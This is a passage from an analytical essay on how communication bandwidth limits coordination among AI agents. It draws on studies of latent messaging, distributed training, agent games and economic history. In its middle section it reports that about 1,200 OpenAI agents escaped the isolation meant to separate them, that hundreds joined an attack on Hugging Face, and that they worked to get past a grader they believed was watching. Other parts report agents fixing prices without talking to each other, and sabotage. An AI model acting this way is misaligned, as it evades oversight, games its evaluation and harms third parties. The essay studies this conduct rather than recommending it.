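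*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) proves the general result that, if messages are free, agents do best by reporting everything they observe at every step. Every agent then has the same information, so the team can plan as one agent with many sensors, and the planning problem drops from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. If the agents' combined observations also reveal the exact state of the world, computers can solve the problem efficiently.

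This large theoretical benefit rests on strong assumptions. Messages cost nothing and arrive instantly and without errors, and every agent remembers every message it has received. The channel must also be wide enough to carry each agent's full observation at every step, which is 20 bits in the tile game but could be a video stream for a robot. Once messages can have any cost, the worst case is as hard as with no communication, because the agents also have to plan when a message is worth sending. Choosing what to send is sometimes simpler. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that in one such model with a constant cost per message, an agent can do as well as possible by sending either its latest observation or nothing.

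### Sending internal states in place of text

The most direct test of bandwidth for language models is to replace their text messages with something much larger. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state and passes it to the layer above. Each layer also computes two more lists for each token, a key and a value. In a process called attention, the model compares each later token with the earlier keys and draws on the values of the best matches. The model stores its keys and values in a cache to avoid recomputing them.

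An agent can pass on either kind of state. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) introduces Interlat, a method that sends the last layer's hidden state for each token of a message through an adapter to the other agent. Liu explains that if an agent instead hands its whole cache to a copy of itself, the copy can continue as though it had read the same text. Both methods need access to the inside of the models, so outsiders can't use them with models they can reach only through a company's website or programming interface.

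LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced, works with agents that all run the same model:

1. The first agent reads the question and its instructions, which fills its cache.
2. It reasons for up to 80 steps without writing any words. At each step it takes the hidden state from its last layer, multiplies it by a fixed matrix so that it resembles an ordinary input, and feeds it back in where the next token would go.
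3. The system copies the agent's keys and values from every layer and places them in front of the next agent's cache, layer by layer.
4. The next agent does its own reasoning with that material available. Only the last agent writes an answer in words.

This requires no training, because every copy uses the same layers in the same way.

Two different models can't swap caches directly, since they may divide text into different tokens and have different numbers of layers. Even where the sizes match, the numbers in their caches mean different things. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a small network to translate between each pair of models, leaving the models themselves unchanged. Both models first read the same question. The system matches up their tokens and pairs their layers, starting from the last. The network then combines the two caches and adds the result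 to the receiver's own cache, with a switch at each layer that can turn the addition off.

| System | Accuracy compared with text | Speed compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues: four agents in a chain | +2.8% on average | 4 times as fast |
| Zou and colleagues: specialists and a summariser | +4.6% on average | 4.3 times as fast |
| Fu and colleagues: two different models | +3.1 to +5.4 points | 2.5 times as fast |

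LatentMAS teams also generated 71% to 84% fewer tokens than teams that used text. Zou and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights and smaller Llama models. In their main tests, Fu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, as the receiver. We can't infer much about the largest models of late 2026 from results at this scale.

Combining the models' caches saves substantial time, mainly because the sender doesn't have to write a message. In one timing by Fu and colleagues, writing an 80-token message took 1,312 milliseconds, while combining the caches took 90. The whole exchange took 1,596 milliseconds with text and 445 with caches.

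The accuracy gains are small compared with the increase in capacity. According to Zou and colleagues' theory, a single step of wordless reasoning in Qwen3-14B can express as much as 471 tokens. The measured gain over text was a few percent, and zero on some tests. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the chain of agents scored 3.4 points higher with internal states than with text, a difference of about one problem.

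Even those gains may not come from communication. Fu and colleagues ran a control in which the sender and the receiver were the same model, so the sender had no different knowledge to contribute. Averaged over four tests, the receiver scored 41.5% after ordinary fine-tuning with no partner, 46.4% when paired with a copy of itself and 47.9% when paired with a different model. Pairing with a copy therefore gave about three-quarters of the improvement. Text messages from the different model brought the receiver to only 42.6%. Part of the benefit seems to come from the trained network and the second pass over the question. Both models had read the same question, so the experiment didn't test whether internal states are better for passing on facts that only one agent has.

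Link speed matters more when agents exchange internal states instead of text. Qwen3-14B's key-value cache takes up about 1.3 million bits per token at 16 bits per number. A gigabit link needs 1.3 seconds to carry the cache for 1,000 tokens, but only 32 microseconds to carry the same tokens as text. Inside a data centre with links of 400 gigabits a second, the cache takes about three milliseconds. Bandwidth could therefore be the bottleneck for agents that exchange caches across the ordinary internet, but it almost never would be for agents that exchange text.

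### Averaging weights during training

Bandwidth is most clearly the bottleneck when copies of a model train together, the case Hinton uses to compare AI with people. In the standard method, the machines average their proposed weight changes, called gradients, after every step, and none can start the next step until the averaging is done.

Suppose a model has 10 billion weights, each step takes 10 seconds of computing, and the machines share gradients at 16 bits per weight over gigabit links. Sending 160 billion bits takes 160 seconds, so a step takes 170 seconds and the chips sit idle for most of it. Doubling the bandwidth cuts the step to 90 seconds, while doubling the speed of the chips cuts it only to 165, so bandwidth is the bottleneck by the test set out earlier. This is why companies that train large models pack their chips into data centres with very fast connections.

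Researchers have found ways to train a model across many machines with much less communication. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023), eight workers each train a copy of the model alone for 500 steps. They then average the changes in their weights, apply that average to a shared copy and resume training from that copy. On models with up to 400 million weights, this worked as well as averaging at every step while communicating 500 times less. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. The machines exchanged updates every 100 steps and compressed them to 8 bits per weight.

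In the example above, exchanging weights every 500 steps would mean 5,000 seconds of computing followed by 160 seconds of sending. Doubling the bandwidth would then save less than 2% of the total time. Better algorithms can therefore remove a bandwidth bottleneck without changing the cable, although the bottleneck may return as models grow or chips become faster.

The copies in these examples also face few of the other difficulties of coordination. They start from the same weights, follow the same schedule and minimise the same measure of error, and none has to persuade another of anything. The coordination that remains is mostly transferring numbers between them.

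### What happens when agents lose their messages

Agents in practice are rarely so well matched, and the clearest evidence that they need to communicate comes from experiments that remove their messages. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game in which teams of three explore, trade, craft tools and fight. Some tasks need several agents to act on the same target in the same step, while others need one agent to finish what another started within a few steps. ALEM scores ordinary progress and these joint tasks separately, each as a percentage of the maximum reward.

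They then removed one ability at a time in the hardest setting, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, both released in the first half of 2026. The table gives the scores on joint tasks.

| Set-up | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| No notes to self | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning reduced (Gemini) or off (Gemma) | 9.7 | 5.5 |

Losing messages hurt both models more than losing anything else. The loss had a much smaller effect on ordinary progress, where Gemini fell from 13.8 to 11.6 and Gemma rose from 7.3 to 8.3. The agents used their messages for what joint tasks require. About 41% of Gemini's messages assigned an action to a teammate, 39% proposed a shared target and 36% dealt with timing.

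This experiment compares agents that have a channel with agents that have none, so it measures the value of connectivity. Gemini's messages averaged only 132 characters. A faster link would not have let agents read them sooner, because the game moves in steps and agents read their messages at the next step. This is consistent with the results from the GPT-5.6 programming teams described earlier, where workers could already report to a lead and letting everyone message everyone brought no measurable benefit.

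Teams with the same channel also achieved very different results with it. GPT-5.4 scored 11.8 on ordinary progress, close to Gemini's score, but only 4.2 on joint tasks. Six mixed-model teams scored an average of 3.3 points lower on joint tasks than the same models did when each played with copies of itself.

### How much of a reported gain is noise

Gemini's drop from 17.5 to 5.3 is hard to attribute to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for its score with messages is 13.5 to 21.5. Many reported gains from coordination are much smaller, which makes them harder to distinguish from the normal variation in agents' scores between identical runs.

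Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured that variation on 100 customer-service tasks for an online shop, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Their experiment compared two ways for agents to share warnings about failed attempts against a baseline with no sharing. Each agent tried every task twice. No warnings existed yet on the first attempt, so the model had the same instructions and tools in all three set-ups, and the scores should have differed only by chance.

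In the first run, the conditions differed by up to 18 percentage points. That gap was statistically significant, but when the researchers repeated the experiment, it was 3 points in the other direction. The cleanest comparison, between no sharing and one of the warning systems, showed a difference of 10 points in the first run and 0 in the second. Combining the runs gives a difference of 5 points, with a confidence interval from −2 to +12. The widest combined interval reached about 15 points.

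Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then looked at ten improvements that other researchers had reported for multi-agent designs. Seven were below 12 points, including a 6-point gain on Silo-Bench, and an eighth was between 12 and 15. They present this only as an illustration, because the ten results come from other models and tasks, and the noise varies a lot with both. It was close to zero when the same model handled airline bookings, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed gaps of 3 to 20 points on the shop tasks, in a smaller sample of 30.

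The researchers' own warning systems made no detectable difference. On the second attempt, when the agents had warnings to use, all three set-ups succeeded on 54% of tasks. But the set-ups' results differed on relatively few tasks, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The researchers calculate that reliably detecting a 5-point improvement on this test would take about 1,565 tasks for each set-up, or 1,003 if both attempt the same tasks. For a 20-point improvement, the figures are 93 and 61. Although experiments with a few dozen tasks can show that losing all contact is disastrous, they are too small to show whether a somewhat better channel helps a little.

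### The telegraph and the mobile phone

Economists have studied cases in which people suddenly gained a new or faster channel while much else stayed the same. Claudia Steinwender's *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018) examines the cotton trade before and after the transatlantic telegraph cable opened in July 1866. Merchants in New York had to decide how much cotton to ship to Liverpool, where the textile industry bought it. News of the Liverpool price had taken about ten days to reach them by steamship, but with the cable it arrived within a day.

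The average gap between the two cities' cotton prices fell by about a third and became much steadier. Exports rose and followed current demand in Liverpool more closely. Steinwender estimates the efficiency gain at about 8% of the annual value of cotton exports.

The transatlantic cable improved coordination by reducing latency. Steamships already connected New York and Liverpool, and they could carry far more information than the cable, which sent about eight words a minute. A single ship with 10,000 letters of 300 words each delivered 3 million words, which would have taken the cable 260 days to send. But a merchant needed only a few words a day. Specifying one of 128 possible prices takes seven bits, and that information was worth much more when it was fresh, even though the cotton itself still crossed the ocean by ship.

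Robert Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007) studied sardine fishing in Kerala, India, where mobile phone coverage reached three regions at different times between 1997 and 2001. Crews usually had time and fuel to visit only one beach market a day, and before they had phones, they couldn't find out at sea where buyers were waiting. One morning in January 1997, eleven crews at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their catch, while 27 buyers at markets within 15 kilometres were about to leave without fish.

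With phones, crews called several markets before choosing where to land. About a third began to sell outside their home market, where almost all had sold before. Price differences between markets shrank sharply, and waste, which had been 5% to 8% of the catch, nearly disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8%, and consumers paid about 4% less. Because the same changes occurred in each region as phones arrived, a general trend across Kerala is unlikely to explain them.

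Connectivity mattered most in this case, because the crews had previously had no way to contact a market from the water. A price and the number of boats already at the beach fit into a sentence, so enough bandwidth for video would have added very little. Speed mattered only in that the news had to arrive before the boat landed and the fish spoiled. The crews also didn't need a common plan. Each went where it expected the best price, which was enough to get the fish to the buyers.

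## Coordination over slow channels and without any channel

A fishing crew in Kerala needed only a sentence over the phone to pick a market. AI agents have organized far larger efforts with messages about as short, and in some tests they have coordinated without exchanging messages at all.

### A message board for 1,200 agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The fullest account of how they organized is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research group that evaluates AI systems, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

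OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own exercise in a security evaluation. The evaluation's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the required way. Late on July 8, an agent stuck on one of these posted a 47-character request for ideas in a storage area that other agents could read. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

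The agents made up their own conventions for messages. They began each one with a word marking it as a question, an answer or a result, and often added the names of the sender and the intended reader. About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same exercise as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became a leading coordinator. It split the search for a way to pass the evaluation into several projects and assigned agents to them.

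The attack grew out of this work. On July 11, one agent posted a discovery, a second confirmed it, and a third set up a place on the board for related work. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board. Agents specialized in separate parts of the job, which they called lanes, and a few coordinators assigned the lanes.

### How few bits the board carried

METR counted 63,363 readable messages by the end of July 13, leaving out files. Suppose that each was 200 characters long and each character took 8 bits. The board opened at about 23:00 UTC on July 8, so the period lasted 121 hours, or 435,600 seconds:

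63,363 × 200 × 8 / 435,600 ≈ 230 bits per second

The rate in the table is for the whole board and is based on 200 characters per message. That length is a guess from the messages that METR reprints, which run from under 50 characters to about 250. If every message had been 250 characters long, the rate would have been 290 bits per second.

| Traffic, July 8 to 13 | Entries | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
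| Questions, answers, ideas and results | 63,363 | 230 |
| Plans, claims, holds and vetoes | 3,810 | 14 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 11 |
| Pieces of files | 972,978 | 3,600 |
| Unclassified, probably mostly pieces of files | 75,169 | 280 |

The second row understates how much of the traffic was about organizing work, because METR sorted messages by their opening words and many replies also settled who would do what.

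The board averaged 230 bits, or 29 characters, per second, about what three of Zheng and Meister's advanced typists could produce. If we count one bit of information per character, as they do, the rate falls to 29 bits per second, which is less than one person speaking. The true rate was probably between these two figures, because the agents abbreviated heavily. Traffic peaked on July 11, but even an hour ten times busier than average would have needed only 2,300 bits per second. A gigabit link could carry all five days of traffic, including files, in two seconds.

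The board was a poor way to share files. Each entry held only a short line, so agents had to split files into about 190 pieces on average, and almost a quarter of the files that METR identified were incomplete or corrupted. Some agents used outside services to pass files instead. Longer entries would have helped with file sharing, but the trouble agents had with ordinary messages had other causes.

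### Why so little was enough

Most of the agents already wanted the same thing. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 hoped to learn how the evaluation was scored, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. METR didn't check these classifications in detail, but the gap is large. Because the agents already shared a goal, a short notice that something useful had turned up could prompt hundreds of them to act.

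Agents also helped when they had nothing to gain. Some ended their own runs early, sacrificing their own exercise, to get information for the rest. METR noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings. That might explain the behavior, but METR didn't investigate whether it did.

The agents were also very similar. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's investigators often found the messages too terse to understand, but other agents seemed to understand them immediately. The investigators suggest that similar models working on similar tasks already shared much of the context before reading the messages.

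The coordinator reduced what each agent had to know. A good assignment named the recipient, the piece of work and the pieces others had already taken, so the recipient didn't need to follow the whole board. METR estimates that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator.

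### What strained the group

One of the coordinator's first complaints was "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." Agents introduced words such as "hold", "veto" and "owner" to avoid interfering with each other's work, and these sometimes worked well. One team had agreed that only one agent would write to a shared file. The file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate with a copy looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

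Other agents ignored the rules. One agent kept to a hold but noted that many others were violating it. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to wait. A hold was easy to send, but nothing enforced it, so an agent that hadn't read it or didn't care could carry on.

In a riskier case, an agent announced a plan, said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and proceeded when no veto came within about 40 seconds. That is a short time for an agent in the middle of other work to check the board, read the proposal and judge it, and a faster link would hardly have given the others more time.

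The board's size became a problem within a day. By the evening of July 9, its top-level list of entries had reached 14 megabytes, or about 3.5 million tokens at four characters per token. An agent created a mailbox, a separate place where others could leave messages for it, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first. It then tried to write to a colleague's mailbox, but the colleague didn't have one. Mailboxes eventually spread, and METR counts 19,504 messages that used them. They sped up reading by giving each agent a shorter list to look through.

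Anyone could post under any name. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action that nobody wanted. Several agents then began adding digital signatures to important messages, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

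The group also organized around a false belief. Agents thought a grader would read the record of their work and fail them for taking a shortcut, and they spent much of their effort on getting around this check. OpenAI had set up no such check, but none of the agents knew that, so none could have told the others over any channel.

### How much the coordination helped

The agents wanted a general way past the scoring system but didn't find one during the period METR studied. METR finds it hard to say how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction. But it lists some results that it thinks even a very long-running agent could not have achieved alone, partly because some experiments required one agent to finish while others watched what happened.

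Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, so nobody knows how far the attack would have got. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warns that their analysis may overstate how impressive the coordination was.

An experiment gives a somewhat better comparison, though not a clean one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which also reported the sabotage and price-fixing mentioned earlier, gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. A team running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million, so the team found about three times as many flaws per token. But about half of the team's flaws were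 outside the parts of the code that the separate agents had been told to search. Within those parts, the team and the separate agents used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

The forum may still have been useful. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, and the team's agents built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. But those agents were also free to choose where to look, so the experiment can't separate the value of communicating from the value of that freedom.

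### Two million agents and few replies

Agents can have a working channel and barely use it. MoltBook is a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) published test posts there from accounts that looked like ordinary members to see what the other agents would do.

| Test post | Number | No reply | What the replies achieved |
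|---|---|---|---|
| A very hard exam question | 2,158 | 98.4% | 4 of 35 threads contained a correct answer |
| A school maths problem, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments solved it |
| A number, with a request to post the next one | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments were right |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that many MoltBook agents ran on, answered 15.7% of the exam questions correctly by itself, while the network correctly answered 0.19% of all the questions.

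Lack of ability explains little of the failure on the maths problems. Twelve of the 17 comments attempted a solution, and 11 of those were right, even though a correct solution required combining facts from several other comments. The agents could solve the problems but hardly ever started on them. Elsewhere on the site, conversations rarely went beyond one round of replies, even under popular posts.

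MoltBook had over a thousand times as many agents as the OpenAI board, and they were all connected, but they shared no task, and a member lost nothing by ignoring a stranger's question. On the OpenAI board, the answer to one agent's question could help hundreds of others pass. This difference in motive seems the most likely explanation for the silence on MoltBook, but the two groups also ran on different models with different instructions. Agents that didn't reply to a post may have read it and moved on, or never seen it. Extra bandwidth would have gone unused in either case.

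### Sellers that match prices

Removing a direct channel doesn't necessarily stop agents from coordinating. Anthropic had three to eight Claude agents sell in a market with the same wholesale cost, and told each to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

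*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026) examined this more closely. Four sellers who could not communicate set prices simultaneously in each of 200 rounds. Each saw a table of everyone's prices over the last 20 rounds, along with its own sales and profits. Each unit cost 1.00 to make. If each seller chose its most profitable price given the others' prices, they would all charge 1.33. Their combined profit would be highest if they all charged 2.05.

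A seller can gain by undercutting a high price, but the high price can still last. If all four sellers charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. A seller that drops to 1.50 earns 0.34 for that round, and its rivals earn 0.08 each. But the rivals see the cut in the next table. If they respond by competing and everyone ends up at 1.33, each earns 0.08. The seller that cut its price gained 0.14 once and now earns 0.12 less per round than it did at 2.05, so two such rounds more than cancel the gain.

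Lee measured how far average profit π had moved from the competitive level towards the highest joint level:

Δ = (π − π at 1.33) / (π at 2.05 − π at 1.33)

A market of four Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers reached 79%, four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sellers reached 72%, and DeepSeek's cheapest model reached 24%. GPT-5 nano sellers gained nothing because their prices drifted above 2.05 and drove customers away. These were all cheap models with their reasoning turned down or off, so stronger ones may behave differently.

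Mixing models from different companies did not significantly change prices on average, which suggests that similarity between models is not the main reason prices stayed up. Similar models might still find it easier to settle on a price together, since each can predict the others' choices from its own reasoning. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened high, did better at keeping prices up than the single-model markets of the models they combined, and those that included Claude did worse. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly more competitive than the average single-model market. Gemini also earned less than its Claude or DeepSeek partners, which priced a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, so the threat of retaliation can't fully explain the high prices either.

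Whatever kept prices high, these sellers had a channel in their posted prices. Prices ran from 0.00 to 5.00 in steps of 0.01, so each was one of 501 options, or about 9 bits. With four sellers, that is at most 36 bits per round. The sellers couldn't use this channel to explain themselves or make promises, but they could see each other's prices and respond.

### When similarity replaces messages

To test coordination without a channel, researchers must also remove the history. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate in that situation. Suppose two people must each choose a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if they choose the same one. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time. People do much better because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100. The rules don't favour 50, but each player can expect the other to notice it. Schelling called an answer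 that stands out in this way a focal point.

The coordination index measures how well a group does this. It is the chance that two players drawn at random gave the same answer. If 60% of a large group chooses 50, 20% chooses 1 and 20% chooses 100, the index is

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44

so two of them match 44% of the time without having exchanged a bit.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models two sets of questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The main comparison used open models such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-oss-120B. The models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer more often depended on culture. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option closed that gap. Groups from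 a single model family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups because their answers varied less.

More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a longer justification and then defaulted to the first option in the list, which was useless as a focal point because the researchers had shuffled the options. A focal point works only if both sides notice the same feature, and an agent can't ensure that by reasoning longer on its own.

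The models' lead over people was largest when the instruction was to pick an answer, with no mention of matching anyone, and it shrank when the instruction was to coordinate. Much of the agreement among models therefore comes from a tendency to give the same answer whether or not that is useful.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play single-round games without exchanging messages. Each copy was told that the other player was the same model. Some games rewarded the copies for choosing the same action, and others for choosing different actions. A score of 1 meant the best possible joint result, 0 the result at a standard equilibrium without coordination, and −1 the worst possible result. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in almost every game. The 11 smaller open models varied a lot, but most did reasonably well in games that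 rewarded the same action. Several scored below −0.5 in games that rewarded different actions, including Gemma 3 12B, which had scored well in the same-action games.

### When similarity causes collisions

A strong shared preference helps agents when they need to meet but hurts them when they need to divide jobs. Two copies of an agent choose independently between jobs A and B, and each picks A with probability p. They choose the same job with probability p² + (1 − p)² and different jobs with probability 2p(1 − p). These add up to 1, so any increase in the chance of matching reduces the chance of splitting the work by the same amount. If p is 0.5, both chances are one half. If p is 0.95, the copies match 90.5% of the time and split the work only 9.5% of the time.

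Something like this happened when Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together. All of them started at the same time on the same model, and 18 created a branch, a separate line of work in the code repository, with the name "mvp-game-loop". The number of possible names is practically unlimited, yet two agents drawn at random had at least this chance of having chosen the same one:

(18 × 17) / (30 × 29) ≈ 35%

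This meant that more than half of the agents had claimed the same place for different work. The same result would have been excellent if they had been trying to find each other.

The operator could have prevented it by giving each of the 30 agents its own number before they started and telling each agent to include its number in branch names. Each number needs only five bits. Agents can also coordinate by using any difference that already exists between them. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the game that rewarded choosing different actions, possibly because one copy played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2.

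Coordination is harder in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the open models in two-team games with four to six agents in total. When each agent had two actions to choose from, most models scored below 0 in several of the games. With three actions, nearly all did so in nearly every game. They left out the two strongest models because they were too expensive to run, so we don't know whether those would have done better.

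Having a channel doesn't guarantee that agents use it to avoid duplication. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents could communicate and were told to work together while each building something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents on similar projects then ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

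The worst collision occurred among agents sharing a system that could accept only a limited number of jobs. They had no other means of coordinating, and they all came up with the same tactic of running a background program that requested a place 30 times a second. Requesting more often makes sense for one agent if the others don't, but when they all do it, the requests crowd each other out. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

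Almost none of those requests carried new information, because each repeated what the same agent had asked a thirtieth of a second earlier. A faster link to the queue would have let the agents ask even more often. A rota would have served them better, because each agent would have needed to send a request only when its turn came. Telling each of 32 agents its place in the order takes five bits per agent.

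## The limit on reading and combining messages

Even if bandwidth were unlimited, agents would still need time to read messages. A five-bit message is enough to signal an agent's turn, but on larger projects agents may need to know what many others have found, and the amount of reading grows much faster than the number of agents.

### When everyone reads everything

Suppose 100 agents each write 1,000 tokens per round, and all of them read everything. Each agent then reads 99,000 tokens a round, about the length of a novel, and fills a million-token context window in about ten rounds. Together the agents write 100,000 tokens per round but read 9.9 million. If N agents each write m tokens, the total amount of reading is

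N × (N − 1) × m

so doubling the team to 200 agents roughly quadruples it, to 39.8 million tokens.

A gigabit link delivers 99,000 tokens to an agent in about three milliseconds. If the agent processes 5,000 tokens a second, reading them takes about 20 seconds, over 6,000 times as long. An infinitely fast link would shorten the round by less than 0.02%. A person would need about five hours to read the same text, so agents' faster reading lets them keep up with far more colleagues than people can.

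Agents can also read less. The OpenAI agents whose message board index grew to 14 megabytes did this by setting up mailboxes, and people in organizations have always had to limit what they read.

### How firms save on reading

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992) asks how finely a team should divide its work. In a larger team, each member can specialize in a narrower part of the job and get better at it, but the parts become harder to fit together. Output per worker in a team of n is

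y(n) = B(n) − C(n)

where B is the benefit of specialization and C is the cost of coordination. The team should grow until one more member adds as much to C as to B. Becker and Murphy argue that this usually limits specialization before the size of the market does. A city often has several paediatricians with much the same skills, for example, although they could have divided the field more finely.

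As a made-up example, let B be 10√n and C be n, which makes 25 the best team size. Suppose a tenth of C is time spent waiting for messages to arrive and the rest is time spent reading and discussing them. Instant delivery would raise the best size to 31, while halving the time for reading and discussion would raise it to 83. Becker and Murphy also count conflicts of interest, such as shirking, among the costs of coordination, and a faster channel may not reduce those.

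Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont's *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994) looks more closely at the time spent reading messages. In their model, a firm has to process a steady flow of new information. People get quicker at handling the same kind of item with repetition, so specialization saves time. But someone then has to spend time reading the specialists' reports and combining them. The efficient networks in the model look like pyramids, in which each person reports to one other and the information ends up with one person at the top.

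The 100 agents could do the same in ten groups. One summarizer per group would read ten reports of 1,000 tokens and write a 1,000-token summary, and an eleventh reader would combine the ten summaries. The eleven readers would process 110,000 tokens instead of 9.9 million. However, the eleventh reader would see only 10,000 tokens of summaries in place of the 100,000 tokens that the team wrote. If a fact in report 3 matters only in combination with a fact in report 87, each summarizer may leave out its fact, and then nobody will connect the two.

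### One expert for many workers

Firms also save by not teaching everyone everything. In the model that Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, introduced, workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to an expert. Suppose each worker meets one problem per period and passes up a share q of them, and the expert spends a fraction h of a period on each question. N workers then take up N × h × q of the expert's time. Since the expert has one period to give, the number of workers the expert can serve is

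N = 1 / (h × q)

If h is 0.1 and workers refer 20% of their problems to an expert, one expert can serve 50 workers. If h falls to 0.05, the expert can serve 100.

If a period is an hour, h measures the six minutes the expert spends taking in each question, working out the answer and explaining it. A gigabit link delivers the question in far less than a millisecond, so doubling the link's speed would save almost none of the six minutes. A slow link would make the worker wait longer, but the expert could answer someone else's question in the meantime.

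Communication technology does reduce h when it saves the expert's own time. For example, an engineer who can telephone a factory may not have to drive there. But this benefit comes from having a connection, and a faster line adds very little once calls go through immediately.

Halving h may not let an expert serve more people. When help takes less time, workers have less reason to learn the solutions themselves, so they ask more often. If h falls to 0.05 but workers now pass 40% of their problems to the expert, the expert still serves 50. The model therefore doesn't predict whether reducing h raises or lowers the number of workers per expert, but it does predict that the number rises if workers can look up more answers themselves. If h stays at 0.1 and workers pass on only 10% of their problems, the expert can serve 100.

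In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard estimate that hierarchies of this kind raise the output of US lawyers by at least 30%.

### A test on manufacturing firms

In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), Bloom, Garicano and two other economists tested the model on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without head office's permission, who decided on hiring and new products, and how many people reported to them directly. The economists matched the answers to records of each firm's software and networks.

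| Technology | What it makes easier | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Internal data links between sites | Asking for and sending instructions | Plant managers had less autonomy; no significant change in how many people they managed |
| Company-wide databases | Looking up information about the business | Plant managers had more autonomy |
| Software for designing and making parts | Solving production problems on the factory floor | Workers had more autonomy, and plant managers managed more people |

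Bloom and colleagues illustrate the effect of faster communication with ambassadors, who a century ago could decide matters of war and peace because instructions from home took so long to arrive. Faster communication moved those decisions back to the capital. Firms with better communication links also made more decisions at the centre, which gives the people there more to read. Managers supervised more people where technology reduced those people's need to ask them questions.

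The results fit the model well, but the study recorded only whether a firm had data links, not how fast they were, and its main comparisons are correlations. To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers used differences in telephone companies' prices and in firms' distance from SAP, the leading seller of company-wide databases, and the effects became stronger. An alternative theory predicts that better links would give plant managers more autonomy, not less, because they could coordinate with each other and would need head office less.

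### When adding workers reduces output

Computer engineers face a similar problem when they add processors to a system. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, proposed the Universal Scalability Law to describe how much work N processors do compared with one:

throughput = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

The coefficient a measures how much agents have to queue for something only one can use at a time, like workers waiting for Garicano's expert. The coefficient b measures the overhead of keeping every pair of agents up to date with each other. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so this overhead eventually outgrows everything else. The table uses illustrative values of a = 0.03 and b = 0.0005.

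| Workers | Throughput compared with one worker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 |
| 44 | 13.6 |
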